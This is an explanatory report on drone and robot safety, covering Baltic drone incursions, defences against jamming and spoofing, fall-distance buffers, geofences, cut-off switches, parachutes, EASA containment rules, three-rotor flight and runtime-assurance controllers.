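In March 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at Russian Baltic ports came down in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within about 48 hours, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station but injured nobody. The station is less than 50 km from the port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. On 19 May, a NATO fighter shot down another drone over Estonia. The Estonian military said the drone had flown amid heavy Russian jamming and spoofing, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026).

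By December, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace that year, on 12 days. Six came down on its territory, including the one the fighter shot down. The defence minister, Martin Herem, said that thousands of drones had attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia over the same period (ERR News, *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026*, 2026). If there were at least 2,000, fewer than 2% are known to have strayed into Estonia. The true share may be higher, because Estonian radar detects low-flying objects only intermittently.

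Ukraine and the Lithuanian foreign minister accuse Russia of deliberately redirecting the drones. Russian jamming probably contributed to many of the incursions, but the evidence for deliberate steering is weaker. Some targets were up to 1,000 km from Ukraine, and over that distance a heading error of 3 degrees puts a drone 52 km off course. A drone that lost its satellite signals early could have reached Auvere without anyone steering it there. If it lost them only for the last 200 km, it would have needed a heading error of about 14 degrees to get there.

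Other explanations are possible. NDTV's *Ukrainian Drones Stray Into Baltic Airspace, Raising Tensions With Russia* quotes a Swedish military source who said Ukraine was deliberately flying drones close to the border for protection. Ukraine denied this. Herem mentioned mistakes in the drones' settings as well as Russian air defences, and said nobody could explain why a drone that crossed Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November had left its course. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, but WTOP News does not attribute that incursion to jamming.

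### What the defences cost and miss

Authentication is the main defence against false commands. Each message carries a code that only someone with the secret key can compute, and the vehicle ignores messages without a valid code. The owner has to manage the keys, and authentication does not stop jamming. It also fails if a key leaks, because an attacker could then command any machine that shares that key. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each robot, with Unitree's fleet-wide credentials.

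Frequency hopping, in which the radio keeps switching channels, makes jamming harder, but a jammer that covers every channel can still block the signal. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists frequency hopping alongside filters and backup navigation.

Satellite signals can carry authentication codes too. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) rates the extra computing load as low but notes that civilian availability is limited and receivers must support the codes. The authentication proposals that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 also left five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for a drone at 15 m/s to travel 4.5 km.

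A receiver can check for signs of spoofing. A simple power meter detects a crude attack but can miss false signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. Extra antennas help but add weight and cost. *SemperFi*, by Sathaye, LaMountain and colleagues, describes a single-antenna receiver that tries to recover the genuine signals during an attack so that the drone can keep navigating.

Comparing satellite data with readings from other sensors is cheaper, because most drones already carry those sensors. Han and Kim are too optimistic in saying that modern autopilots detect satellite spoofing trivially. According to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026), most defences ignore shifts of up to 10 metres because they look like normal satellite error. A shift of that size is usually safe for a drone flying alone, but it could cause a collision in a tight formation.

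Drones in a swarm can check their positions against one another, but this fails if an attacker shifts all the measured positions by the same amount. If two drones are 5 metres apart and both measured positions move 10 metres east, the drones still appear to be 5 metres apart. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) therefore gives some drones an independent reference, such as a camera that matches its view of the ground to a map. In one test, this cut a 10.1-metre error to 0.39 metres even for drones without a reference of their own. In a simulation with computer-generated camera images, the typical error was 7 cm. Real cameras also have to work in darkness, in fog and over open water, and they need computing power and an up-to-date map.

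A drone that detects the attack still has no reliable way home. *SoK* (2019) suggests recording the pilot's commands, then performing the opposite of each one in reverse order. Wind makes this unreliable. In a steady 3 m/s wind, a drone that could not measure its drift would finish a two-minute return about 360 metres downwind of its starting point. *Towards a Self-rescuing System for UAVs Under GNSS Attack* (Rigoni, Scremin and Conti, 2024) also treats wind as critical and proposes a return method that allows for it.

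A signed update is the software equivalent of an authenticated command. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the robot checks the signature before installing anything. Encryption alone is not enough if the robot contains the key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warned that an attacker could alter Unitree's encrypted updates and the robots might trust them. The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree model then on sale, although nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered file into the update process.

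Signing does not remove mistakes from genuine software, and the flaws Laflamme found were in Unitree's own code. Signing can also prevent owners from fixing flaws themselves. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," but also advised Unitree owners to turn off Bluetooth and use an isolated Wi-Fi network.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary fault

The vehicle's log is rarely enough to prove jamming, because a jammed command link and one blocked by a building both appear as missing messages. Investigators need evidence from outside the vehicle, such as a radio recording or a second machine that failed at the same time. Even that may not prove jamming. At Wallsend, a second drone also showed an interference error, but nobody found the source.

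Spoofing can leave evidence, such as a reported position that moves while the inertial sensors register no matching motion. Reflections from buildings can cause the same disagreement, but they usually affect receivers in different places differently, so spoofing is more likely if several receivers suddenly report the same wrong position. If investigators suspect a false command, they can compare the drone's log with the controller's to look for a command that the controller never sent.

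Other attacks are harder to trace. Disturbing a sensor with sound leaves no malicious code to find. If a drone uses a learned model that keeps adapting in flight, investigators may not know how the model had changed before the crash. Oygenblik (2025), in *FIRA Accepted to USENIX 2026*, announced a forensic tool to determine whether an attack on such a model caused a crash.

Because many civil accidents remain unexplained, some attacks may have gone unrecognised. But a drone's failure to respond to its pilot is weak evidence of an attack. The police drone at Poole drifted away despite repeated return commands, and data from its log suggested that the causes were a loose battery and strong wind.

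## Which safeguards keep a failing drone away from people?

Some safeguards limit where a failing drone comes down and how hard it hits, without trying to restore control. They can therefore work whether the cause is a worn motor, a software bug or a jammer. The simplest is flying over empty ground, which does not depend on a battery or software. The others are geofences, flight termination, parachutes, and limits on weight and speed.

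A safety zone kept clear of people can protect them even when nobody knows why a drone failed. During a light show at Horse Guards Parade in central London, several drones briefly strayed from their positions and two of them fell. According to the AAIB's *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023), both landed in the safety zone beneath the display. The operator found no technical reason in the logs and suspected a local gust.

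### How far a drone travels as it falls

A drone that loses power keeps moving forward while it falls. If air resistance is ignored, a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, so a drone moving at speed v travels

distance = v × √(2h/g)

A drone falling from 20 metres takes about two seconds to reach the ground. In that time it travels forward about 22 metres if it was flying at 11 m/s, or about 50 metres at 25 m/s.

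| Height | At 5 m/s | At 11 m/s | At 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | 22 m | 50 m |
| 50 m | 16 m | 35 m | 80 m |
| 120 m | 25 m | 54 m | 124 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance, while doubling the height adds only 41%.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) uses the same formula and also shows how much room a drone needs before anyone cuts its power. In the worked example, a multirotor 1.5 metres across flies at 10 m/s and up to 100 metres high. If it leaves its planned area, EASA allows 7 metres for position and map errors, 10 metres for the pilot's one-second reaction time, and about 5 metres for braking, for a total of 22 metres. The drone may also have climbed to 113 metres by then, and a fall from that height carries it another 49 metres, counting half its width. People therefore need to be at least 71 metres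 from the edge of the planned flight area.

EASA also offers a simpler rule that makes the final buffer as wide as the drone's maximum height. In this example, the buffer grows from 49 to 114 metres. The simple rule wastes space around a slow drone, but it leaves a margin for factors the formula omits.

Neither method suits an aeroplane that can glide. EASA gives the example of an aeroplane that flies at 30 m/s, climbs to about 150 metres and glides 20 metres for every metre of height it loses. Cutting only the motor could let it glide almost 3 km. If the system also sets the control surfaces to prevent gliding, the buffer shrinks to 151 metres.

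### What wind, drag and delay change

Air resistance slows a falling drone's forward motion, but it also lengthens the fall, which gives the wind more time to push the drone. Geuther, Glaab and colleagues measured the combined effect at NASA's Langley Research Center by cutting the motors of two multirotors flying roughly downwind (*Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, 2020).

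| Drone | Height | Forward speed | Wind | Distance travelled | Excess over the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarot X6 | 39 m | 4.2 m/s | 8 knots | 17.9 m | 6.1 m |
| DJI S1000 | 28.5 m | 4.9 m/s | 6 knots | 15.2 m | 3.1 m |

The Tarot's distance is partly an estimate because the impact cut the power before the last data reached the log. The propellers also kept producing some lift as they slowed, which the simple formula leaves out.

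The team used these drops to work out a buffer for a planned competition in which drones would fly at up to 5 m/s and 30 metres high. The simple formula gives 12.4 metres. With a 15-knot wind behind the drone, the team estimated 21 metres, and its worst simulation gave 22.5. The formula can therefore give much too small a buffer for a slow drone in a fresh wind. However, the team's estimate rests on only two drops, both at less than 5 m/s, and a much faster drone could land short of the formula's distance if drag outweighed the wind.

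Each second between the fault and the cut-off adds 11 metres to the distance a drone travels at 11 m/s, and 25 metres at 25 m/s. An automatic cut-off can therefore work with less empty ground than one that waits for a person to act.

### The drone that left the empty zone at Durham

The drone show at Durham in March 2025 had an empty zone, a geofence and an automatic motor cut-off, but one drone still landed 50 metres outside the zone. It had climbed to 196 metres after vibration corrupted its position and height estimates. The AAIB's *Uvify IFO* (2025) records that the empty zone extended 60 metres in every direction from the display, which was about 50 metres across. The AAIB lists no damage to the drone.

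A 60-metre buffer is wide enough under EASA's simple rule for a drone that stays below 60 metres. At 196 metres, the rule would require a buffer more than three times as wide. A fall from that height would take 6.3 seconds without air resistance. Both drones that NASA dropped reached a steady falling speed of 16 or 17 m/s. A drone limited to that speed would take nearly 13 seconds to fall 196 metres, and a 5 m/s wind could carry it about 60 metres in that time. The AAIB gives neither the wind nor the drone's horizontal position when the motors stopped, so it is unclear how much of the distance came from the fall and how much from drifting during the climb.

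The geofence was a weak protection against this fault because it relied on the same estimates that had caused the climb. If the fence is set at 100 metres and the autopilot estimates that the drone is at 80 metres and sinking, the fence does nothing, even if the drone is really at 150 metres and rising. The cut-off eventually worked, but only after the drone was high enough to fall outside the empty ground.

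The operator said it would inspect every drone's motors and replace worn ones, work with the manufacturers to fix the positioning errors, and enlarge the empty zone until both were done. Only the larger zone would also help against unforeseen faults, which is a good reason to keep it afterwards.

### Geofences that are separate from the autopilot

The weakness at Durham is common. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that ordinary geofences run inside the autopilot and use the same hardware and software that fly the drone. If either fails, the geofence can fail too.

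A navigation module fault caused an experimental fixed-wing drone to disregard its geofence over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025. According to the AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the ground station lost command and control shortly after launch, and the crew could not restore accurate navigation. After confirming that the drone had not strayed over a populated area, they ended the flight, and it came down vertically. Their termination command evidently still got through. The AAIB reports that the operator has since added a way for the drone to switch to other navigation sources and a clear alert for the pilot.

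NASA's Safeguard is a separate box with its own processor, positioning system and connection to a device that ends the flight. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three nested boundaries. The outermost is a fixed line the drone must never cross. The termination line is inside it, set back by the greatest distance the drone could travel after a shutdown. The warning line is further in, where the autopilot still has a chance to turn the drone around.

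The two inner lines move as the drone's speed and height change. By the simple formula, a drone 30 metres up needs about 5 metres of room at 2 m/s and 15 metres at 6 m/s. A fixed line would have to allow for the fastest flight, which would waste space during slower flights.

In one test, an eight-motor drone flew along a street at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone. When Safeguard issued its warning, the drone stopped and backed away, then tried twice more with the same result. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that ignored the warnings, and Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone. In many of these tests, the team used a landing instead of a motor cut-off to avoid wrecking the aircraft, so the tests show that the detection works but provide less evidence about where a falling drone would hit the ground.

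The drop of the Tarot X6 is better evidence because the emergency was real. Geuther and colleagues had planned to fly it toward the boundary. Instead, when the pilot switched from manual to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, went into a landing failsafe and drifted downwind. The safety pilot was still trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the motors, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

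A safety device separate from the autopilot can still fail from the same cause. Young and colleagues tested Safeguard with a network of ground transmitters as a second source of position, because blocked, reflected and jammed signals affect all satellite receivers. The version that Geuther and colleagues flew used two satellite sources instead. It ended the flight if either source failed or if the two disagreed too much, but it could miss a reflected or false signal that shifted both in the same way. The vibration at Durham might also have disturbed a second set of sensors bolted to the same frame.

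A separate geofence also cannot correct a boundary that someone has entered wrongly. In Orlando, the crew had set the fence too close to the audience, so Safeguard would have enforced the wrong boundary.

Weight is another obstacle. Young and colleagues thought a rugged version could weigh 8 ounces (227 grams). A survey drone could carry that easily, but the device would weigh nearly a quarter as much as a show drone like the one at Durham.

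### Will the cut-off work when somebody needs it?

A cut-off does nothing on a normal flight, so a latent failure in it can go unnoticed for months. If a switch fails on average once in 1,000 hours, the chance that it is dead after t hours without a test is

1 − e^(−t/1000)

After 100 hours, the probability that the switch has failed is 9.5%. The average over those 100 hours is about 5%, so roughly one drone in 20 that goes out of control will keep flying when the pilot presses the button.

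Testing the switch before every half-hour flight cuts that average to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. A more realistic test would miss some faults. If it misses a tenth of them, and a workshop checks for those only every 100 hours, the average rises to about one in 200. The calculation also assumes that the drone and the switch fail independently, which may not be true, as the Airspeeder's shared control box showed.

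Designers can reduce the problem in several ways, and each leaves a gap.

| Arrangement | Effect of a fault in the cut-off | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The switch needs power to stop the motors | None until the crew needs it | A dead battery or loose wire disables it |
| The switch needs power to keep the motors running | The drone falls at once | The switch may stick in the "on" position |
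| The radio link reports back to the crew | The crew sees a warning and can land | The link may work while the switch does not |
| The crew tests the cut-off before each flight | The crew finds the fault on the ground | A fault may appear after take-off |

The Airspeeder's kill switch had only the test before take-off to protect it against a hidden fault.

Safeguard's termination system combines two of these arrangements. An open circuit is the signal to terminate, so a broken wire in that circuit should end the flight. The signal then fires a small explosive cutter that severs the motors' power cable. The cutter needs a current of 1 amp to fire, so if its supply is dead, the motors keep running. NASA chose the cutter because a relay able to carry the motors' full current would have been large, heavy and hot.

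An explosive cutter works only once, so nobody can test the one a flight will depend on. Geuther and colleagues tested the circuit around it. On six flights a lamp lit up in place of the cutter, and on two more a cutter severed a spare wire not connected to the drone. They connected a cutter to the motor cable only after these eight flights.

### When the cut-off causes the accident

A switch wired to fail towards "off" can't fail unnoticed, but its failure can bring down a healthy drone. Suppose a fleet flies 100,000 hours, and loss of control and switch failure each occur about once every 1,000 hours. The fleet will have about 100 losses of control. If the switches fail towards "on" and are tested every 100 hours, about five of those drones will keep flying because their switches have already failed. If the switches fail towards "off", none will keep flying, but about 100 healthy drones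 will fall. This wiring therefore suits flights over empty fields but is very dangerous over towns.

Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety*, also suggest matching the safeguard to what is below the drone. A kill switch could be compulsory over unpopulated fields, to stop a drone from drifting into a nearby schoolyard, while a drone over a crowd might need wings so that it can glide clear. They also propose a device that cuts off part of each propeller, so that the drone can no longer stay up but may keep some steering on the way down. This is an attractive compromise for a drone whose motors and autopilot still work, but it would do little for one already tumbling.

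A cut-off that activates when it isn't needed can cause a crash. A 38.9 kg Phoenix Wings Orca crashed near Coventry after it shut down because a controller was still set to "disarm". According to the AAIB's *PW Orca* (2025), the manufacturer had foreseen this mistake and designed the software to ignore a "disarm" signal until the switch had first moved to "arm" and back. In November 2024 the company added a 200-millisecond filter to remove glitches from the controller's signal. The filter defeated this protection, and nobody had repeated the relevant test. The Orca fell into woodland open to the public, about 250 metres from an outdoor activity centre.

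The disarm function makes sense on the ground, where the manufacturer intended it for aircraft that had tipped over or become tangled. After the crash, the operator asked for it to be disabled in flight, and the manufacturer said it was considering a software change. The aircraft would then need a reliable way to tell that it has landed. False height readings made Amazon's MK30 drones shut down in mid-air, so relying on one sensor for this would be risky.

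### What a parachute can and cannot do

A parachute makes a cut-off much less dangerous, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. A 5 kg drone that falls at 17 m/s hits with about 720 joules. If a parachute slows it to 5 m/s, it hits with about 63 joules.

A parachute needs height to open. The Orca's parachute manufacturer set a minimum of 40 metres, but Phoenix Wings raised this to 60 to allow for the aircraft's speed and the time the canopy takes to fill. The Orca was cruising at exactly that height. Its parachute deploys automatically when the aircraft descends faster than 2,000 feet per minute (10 m/s), and even in free fall the aircraft would drop 5 metres before reaching that speed. A working parachute would probably have softened the crash, but it would have opened below the height at which Phoenix Wings considered it fully effective. The parachute offers even less protection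 during take-off and landing, when the aircraft is lower.

The parachute never opened because disarming the motors had disarmed it too. The manufacturer's manual mentioned this, but the operator had not realised it and the operator's training had not covered it. CHIRP's *Short Notice Temporary Danger Areas* calls the arrangement false logic that quality control should have caught. That criticism is fair, because a parachute is most useful when the motors have stopped, so stopping them should not disable it.

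Wind is the other difficulty. EASA calculates the buffer for a parachute landing as

buffer = v × opening time + wind speed × height / descent speed

In EASA's example, a multirotor moving at 10 m/s falls from 113 metres. If its parachute opens in one second and lowers it at 5 m/s, it travels 191 metres in an 8 m/s wind. Without a parachute, the simple formula gives 49 metres. A faster descent would shorten the drift but make the impact harder. The parachute therefore weakens the impact but enlarges the area where the drone could land. This helps most in a town, where even the smaller buffer is unlikely to be free of people.

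EASA gives operators credit for a parachute if it cuts the risk to people by about 90%, and more credit if it cuts it by about 99%. For the higher credit, the parachute must open automatically and EASA itself must verify the design. At either level, no single failure should both cause the loss of control and weaken the parachute. The Orca was flying in Britain, outside EASA's rules, but what happened to it is a clear example of what this condition is meant to prevent.

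### Smaller and slower drones

Weight and speed limits work without detecting a failure or relying on moving parts. Speed has the larger effect on the buffer because it lengthens the reaction distance, the braking distance and the horizontal distance the drone covers as it falls. If the multirotor in EASA's example flew at 20 m/s instead of 10, its braking distance would quadruple and the total distance to keep clear would rise from 71 to about 153 metres.

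A larger drone is more likely to hit someone when it crashes because it sweeps a larger area. EASA assumes an area of 6.5 square metres for a drone up to 1 metre across and 65 square metres for one up to 3 metres. With 500 people outdoors per square kilometre, about one crash in 300 would hit somebody if the drone were in the smaller class, and about one in 30 if it were in the larger. EASA also assumes that a drone under 25 kg will not normally break through a roof, and cites research that people spend at most 10% of their time outdoors, but neither assumption reduces the risk to people at an outdoor event.

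EASA relaxes its demands for very light drones, treating those of up to 900 grams with a top speed of up to 19 m/s as having enough design evidence for the 90% credit. A drone at both limits has about 160 joules of kinetic energy, which could still hurt somebody badly, but most flights would involve much less.

### What regulators require

American rules for small drones mainly restrict how people fly. According to Young and colleagues, the main limits in the basic rules, Part 107, are that the drone must stay in sight, below 400 feet and below 87 knots. By the simple formula, a drone that lost power at both the height and speed limits would travel more than 220 metres horizontally as it fell, but Part 107 sets no buffer distance. Flights beyond sight need separate permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for these flights, Part 108, under which manufacturers would declare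 that their aircraft meet accepted technical standards.

European regulators address drone escapes more directly through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which operators use to apply for permission for riskier flights. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025, and Britain's CAA introduced its own version that April. In the European version, the operator marks out the planned airspace, a margin for recovering from mistakes, and a buffer on the ground. If the drone leaves the margin, the crew or an automatic system must end the flight immediately.

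EASA sets three levels of containment, meaning how reliably the drone must stay inside these limits.

| Level | Leaving the permitted airspace | Leaving the ground buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No single failure likely in one drone's lifetime may cause it, or it must happen less than once in 1,000 hours | No separate design rule |
| Medium | The same | No single failure may cause it |
| High | Even single failures likely only across a whole fleet may not cause it, or it must happen less than once in 10,000 hours | No single failure may cause it |

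An independent flight termination system is one way to meet the medium level. For the high level, EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) requires the drone's designer to obtain a verification report from the agency. Drones under 250 grams need only the low level wherever they fly.

The required level of containment depends on the drone, the reliability of the operation and the number of people nearby. Low containment is enough for a drone up to 1 metre across, flying at less than 25 m/s under the two least demanding reliability levels, if no outdoor crowd within 1 km exceeds 40,000 people and the surrounding area is not extremely densely populated. For the same drone, a crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 requires medium containment, and a larger crowd requires high containment.

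These thresholds seem lenient for drone shows. A show with 10,000 spectators could qualify for low containment, which has no separate rule against a single failure carrying a drone past the buffer. A single worn motor may have done that at Durham. EASA recommends that show operators look for failures that could affect many drones at once and consult the authority on how to adapt the method, but this leaves much to the judgment of operators and the authority.

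The numerical limits are also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a drone escapes less than once in 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours without an escape. The high level would require about 30,000 hours. Most applicants will find it easier to argue that no single failure can cause an escape, but that argument covers only the failures the designer has thought of. EASA's definition of a failure also excludes errors, although EASA acknowledges that errors can cause failures. The software standards required at the medium and high levels cover some programming mistakes, but a crew can still leave a switch in the wrong position, as happened at Coventry.

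## Which safeguards keep a vehicle controllable when something fails?

A drone can stay under control after a part fails if something else can do that part's job. The substitute may be a spare sensor or motor, a different way of flying on the motors that still work, or a simple backup controller that takes over from a complicated one. But the autopilot has to detect the fault in time, and whatever caused the fault must not also disable the substitute.

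### Why three compasses can be as wrong as one

Suppose a drone has two compasses, and one reads 95 degrees while the other reads 181. The autopilot can detect that something is wrong, but it can't determine which compass to use. Detecting the fault would be enough for a robot that can simply stop, but a drone in the air still needs a heading to hold its position.

A third compass can settle the disagreement. If it indicates 92 degrees, the autopilot can use the middle reading, 95, and discount the outlier. If each compass is wrong on a fraction p of flights, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same flight is

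3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, this happens on about one flight in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single compass.

These odds hold only if the faults are independent. If a tenth of the faults come from a cause that disturbs all three compasses at once, the chance of failure rises to about one in 800. The shared cause accounts for four-fifths of those failures, so adding a fourth or fifth compass would hardly help.

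Shared causes are easy to find in the accident reports. The steel and power lines that DJI blamed at the Amsterdam bridge could have disturbed every compass on the drone. If two compasses had the same error, the vote would have rejected the correct one. Likewise, a second computer on Amazon's MK30s running the same faulty update would probably have made the same mistake as the first.

Sensors that work on different principles give better protection. For example, an error in the lidar of Amazon's older MK27 would not normally have affected its metal landing prongs. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (Hashim, 2025) describes backup software that, when satellite signals are lost, navigates with inertial sensors and a camera until a strong signal returns. Fog may make the camera useless, but it does not block satellite signals.

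Drones with six or eight propellers have spare motors. Mark Mueller, who worked on the problem at ETH Zurich, points out in Robohub's *quadrocopter failsafe algorithm recovery after propeller loss* that the extra motors add weight and reduce the payload. The motors also share a battery and are exposed to the same weather, so rain can get into more than one speed controller, as it did at Temple Newsam.

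### How a quadcopter flies on three rotors

A quadcopter has no spare motor, but it can stay up after losing one if the autopilot stops controlling yaw and lets the body spin. The spin speeds up until air resistance balances the propellers' twisting force. To steer, the autopilot tilts the axis of the spin towards where the drone should go. Because the body is turning, the autopilot has to vary each motor's thrust at the right moment in every turn. To land, it lowers the total thrust.

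Lanzon, Freddi and Longhi also developed a control method based on this principle and showed that controlling only part of the drone's orientation is enough to fly it to a chosen point on the ground.

If two opposite propellers carry all the weight, the spin rate is

spin rate = torque per newton of thrust × weight / rotational drag

In *Stability and control of a quadrocopter* (2014), Mueller and D'Andrea calculated that their 0.5 kg drone would spin at 30 radians per second, or nearly five turns a second. They measured about 27 radians per second.

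They also switched off one propeller while the drone was hovering 2 metres up in their laboratory. The drone used two opposite propellers to build up spin, and after 0.62 seconds it was turning fast enough for the new controller to take over. It then held its position, moved a metre sideways and landed softly. With two opposite propellers missing, it could still take off, but it settled about 2.4 metres too low because the propellers produced less thrust than expected on a spinning body. The team could only simulate flight on one propeller, because the propeller would have needed to produce 5.4 newtons and could produce only 3.8.

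#### Leaving the laboratory

Early demonstrations relied on a motion-capture system to measure the drone's position and orientation. sUAS News' *Onboard quadrocopter failsafe* (2014) describes a version that ran on the drone's own small computer and needed only gyroscopes. Since a spinning drone has no fixed front, blinking lights on the arms marked a virtual one so that the pilot could steer with the sticks as before.

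*Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) reports outdoor flights using only GPS and onboard sensors, with one, two and three rotors stopped. The controller treats the missing thrust as a disturbance, much like a gust, so it does not need to detect which rotor has failed. After losing one rotor, the drone overshot its position by less than 10 metres.

Flight on a single rotor was possible because each motor could produce 8.5 newtons of thrust and the drone weighed 7.1 newtons. A heavily loaded survey drone could not do this. The controller also can't keep the drone under control after it loses certain pairs of adjacent rotors. It can handle the loss of two or three rotors only if they fail one after another, because the drone must already be spinning when it loses the second.

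On one rotor, the drone spun at about 2,400 degrees per second, but its gyroscope could measure only 2,000 on each axis. The researchers mounted the flight controller at a 43-degree angle so that no single axis had to measure the whole spin. An ordinary autopilot may be unable to control a drone spinning this fast. In the tests by van Beers and colleagues, fast spins made even quadcopters with four working rotors tumble.

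#### Detecting the failure in time

A hovering quadcopter with a conventional autopilot can be on its side less than 0.4 seconds after a motor stops. Many research flights avoided having to detect the failure that quickly by signalling it directly to the controller. In *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotor Fault-Tolerant Control* (2021), for example, the researchers triggered the failure by hand and used no real fault detector, and the drone settled into a steady spin within two seconds.

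Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, added automatic detection of rotor failures. Their software treats a motor as failed if it turns at a fifth of the commanded speed or less. This check misses a lost propeller because the bare motor still spins. The software therefore also compares the expected thrust with the drone's measured motion.

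In one test, a person used a wooden stick to jam a propeller on a 1.15 kg drone hovering at 1 metre. The software detected the failure within 27 milliseconds. The drone dropped to 0.45 metres, then climbed back while spinning nearly twice a second. In another test, it flew through a forest at 0.8 m/s with a failed rotor, passing through gaps less than a metre wide. Small plates on its legs slowed the spin, and its lidar scanned in all directions.

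Missing propellers took longer to detect than stopped motors. In simulated flights along a curved path at 2 m/s, detecting a missing propeller took 0.18 seconds, and the drone survived 90% of these failures and all of those in which a motor stopped. The system does not yet handle strong wind or the loss of two rotors. It also needs a powerful onboard computer, which adds cost and weight.

If a failure is detected too late, the controller has to stabilize a drone that is already tumbling. Sun, Baert and colleagues (2020) showed in *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* that this is sometimes possible. Their drone recovered after someone tossed it into the air with one rotor not working.

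Three-rotor flight might have saved the police drone that lost a motor at 90 metres over Leicester, if its remaining motors were strong enough. It is less likely to help when an arm folds. Researchers tested it by stopping motors or removing propellers, which left the frame intact, whereas a folding arm shifts the drone's weight and can push one propeller into another. The Matrice 300 at Old Trafford did not survive an attempt to land on three rotors.

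### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance places a simple, trusted monitor between the controller and the motors. It protects against bad commands from the controller, a problem that backup parts cannot fix because the hardware is still working.

1. A complex controller flies the drone. It may be a learned model, a new program or a person.
2. A backup controller has one safe manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a hover. It is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.
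3. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the drone within its limits if it took over now.
4. When the backup is about to run out of room, the monitor gives it control. The complex controller gets control back once the drone is safe again.

Engineers have to prove much less about a complex controller when it is paired with a monitor and a backup. This helps most when the controller is a learned model, because the monitor and the backup stay the same each time the model is retrained. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the F-16 fighter already has such a system. If it predicts that the jet will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. ASTM International's standard F3269 describes the general arrangement.

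#### When to brake for a fence

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a geofence at speed v. If the backup takes t seconds to start working and then brakes at a rate a, the drone needs

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and another 28.1 metres before it stops. The backup must therefore take over before the distance left falls to 35.6 metres. At 5 m/s, 5.6 metres would be enough.

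This rule is abrupt. At 36 metres the complex controller can do as it likes, and a moment later it has no control at all. A control barrier function applies the same rule continuously. It starts from the spare distance h, which is what remains of the distance to the fence, d, after subtracting the stopping distance:

h = d − vt − v²/(2a)

The abrupt rule acts only when h reaches zero. The barrier rule instead limits how fast h may shrink:

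rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the constant α. As h gets smaller, it has to shrink more slowly, so it can approach zero but never pass it. For the drone flying at the fence, this puts a limit on its acceleration u towards the fence:

u ≤ (αh − v) / (t + v/a)

With α set at 0.5 per second, the limits at 15 m/s are:

| Distance to the fence | Spare distance h | What the controller may do |
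|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 64.4 m | Speed up by at most 4.0 m/s² |
| 65.6 m | 30 m | Hold its speed, but not increase it |
| 50 m | 14.4 m | Brake by at least 1.8 m/s² |
| 35.6 m | 0 m | Brake by at least 3.5 m/s² |

The complex controller can still steer along the fence or turn away from it. It only loses the freedom to approach too fast.

#### Flight tests of the method

Singletary and colleagues use a version called Guardrails. It predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately and calculates the smallest margin that the vehicle would have on the way to safety. It then mixes the two commands:

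command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the predicted margin, and β sets how early the backup begins to act. If β is 0.1 per metre, the backup supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 30 metres, half at 7 metres and all of it at zero.

In outdoor tests, the method stopped a quadcopter flying at more than 100 km/h before it crossed a vertical geofence. In September 2024 the team tested Guardrails on a modified F-16, running 14 tests over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The jet stayed within its height limits and geofence, but exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than in the software's model. It also bobbed up and down near the height limits as the balance between pilot and backup kept changing.

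#### What the fence rule takes for granted

The rule depends on the accuracy of its inputs. A position error adds to the distance, so if the estimate could be off by 10 metres, the backup has to act at 45.6 metres. A fixed margin isn't enough if the estimate keeps getting worse, as the Durham drone's height estimate did.

Braking also has to work as expected. A multirotor brakes by tilting, and slowing at 4 m/s² requires a tilt of about 22 degrees. The police drone at Poole had a hidden tilt limit of about 15 degrees, so it could brake at only about 2.6 m/s². If it had flown at a fence at 15 m/s and started its backup 35.6 metres away, it would have crossed the fence at almost 9 m/s and stopped about 15 metres beyond it, ignoring air resistance.

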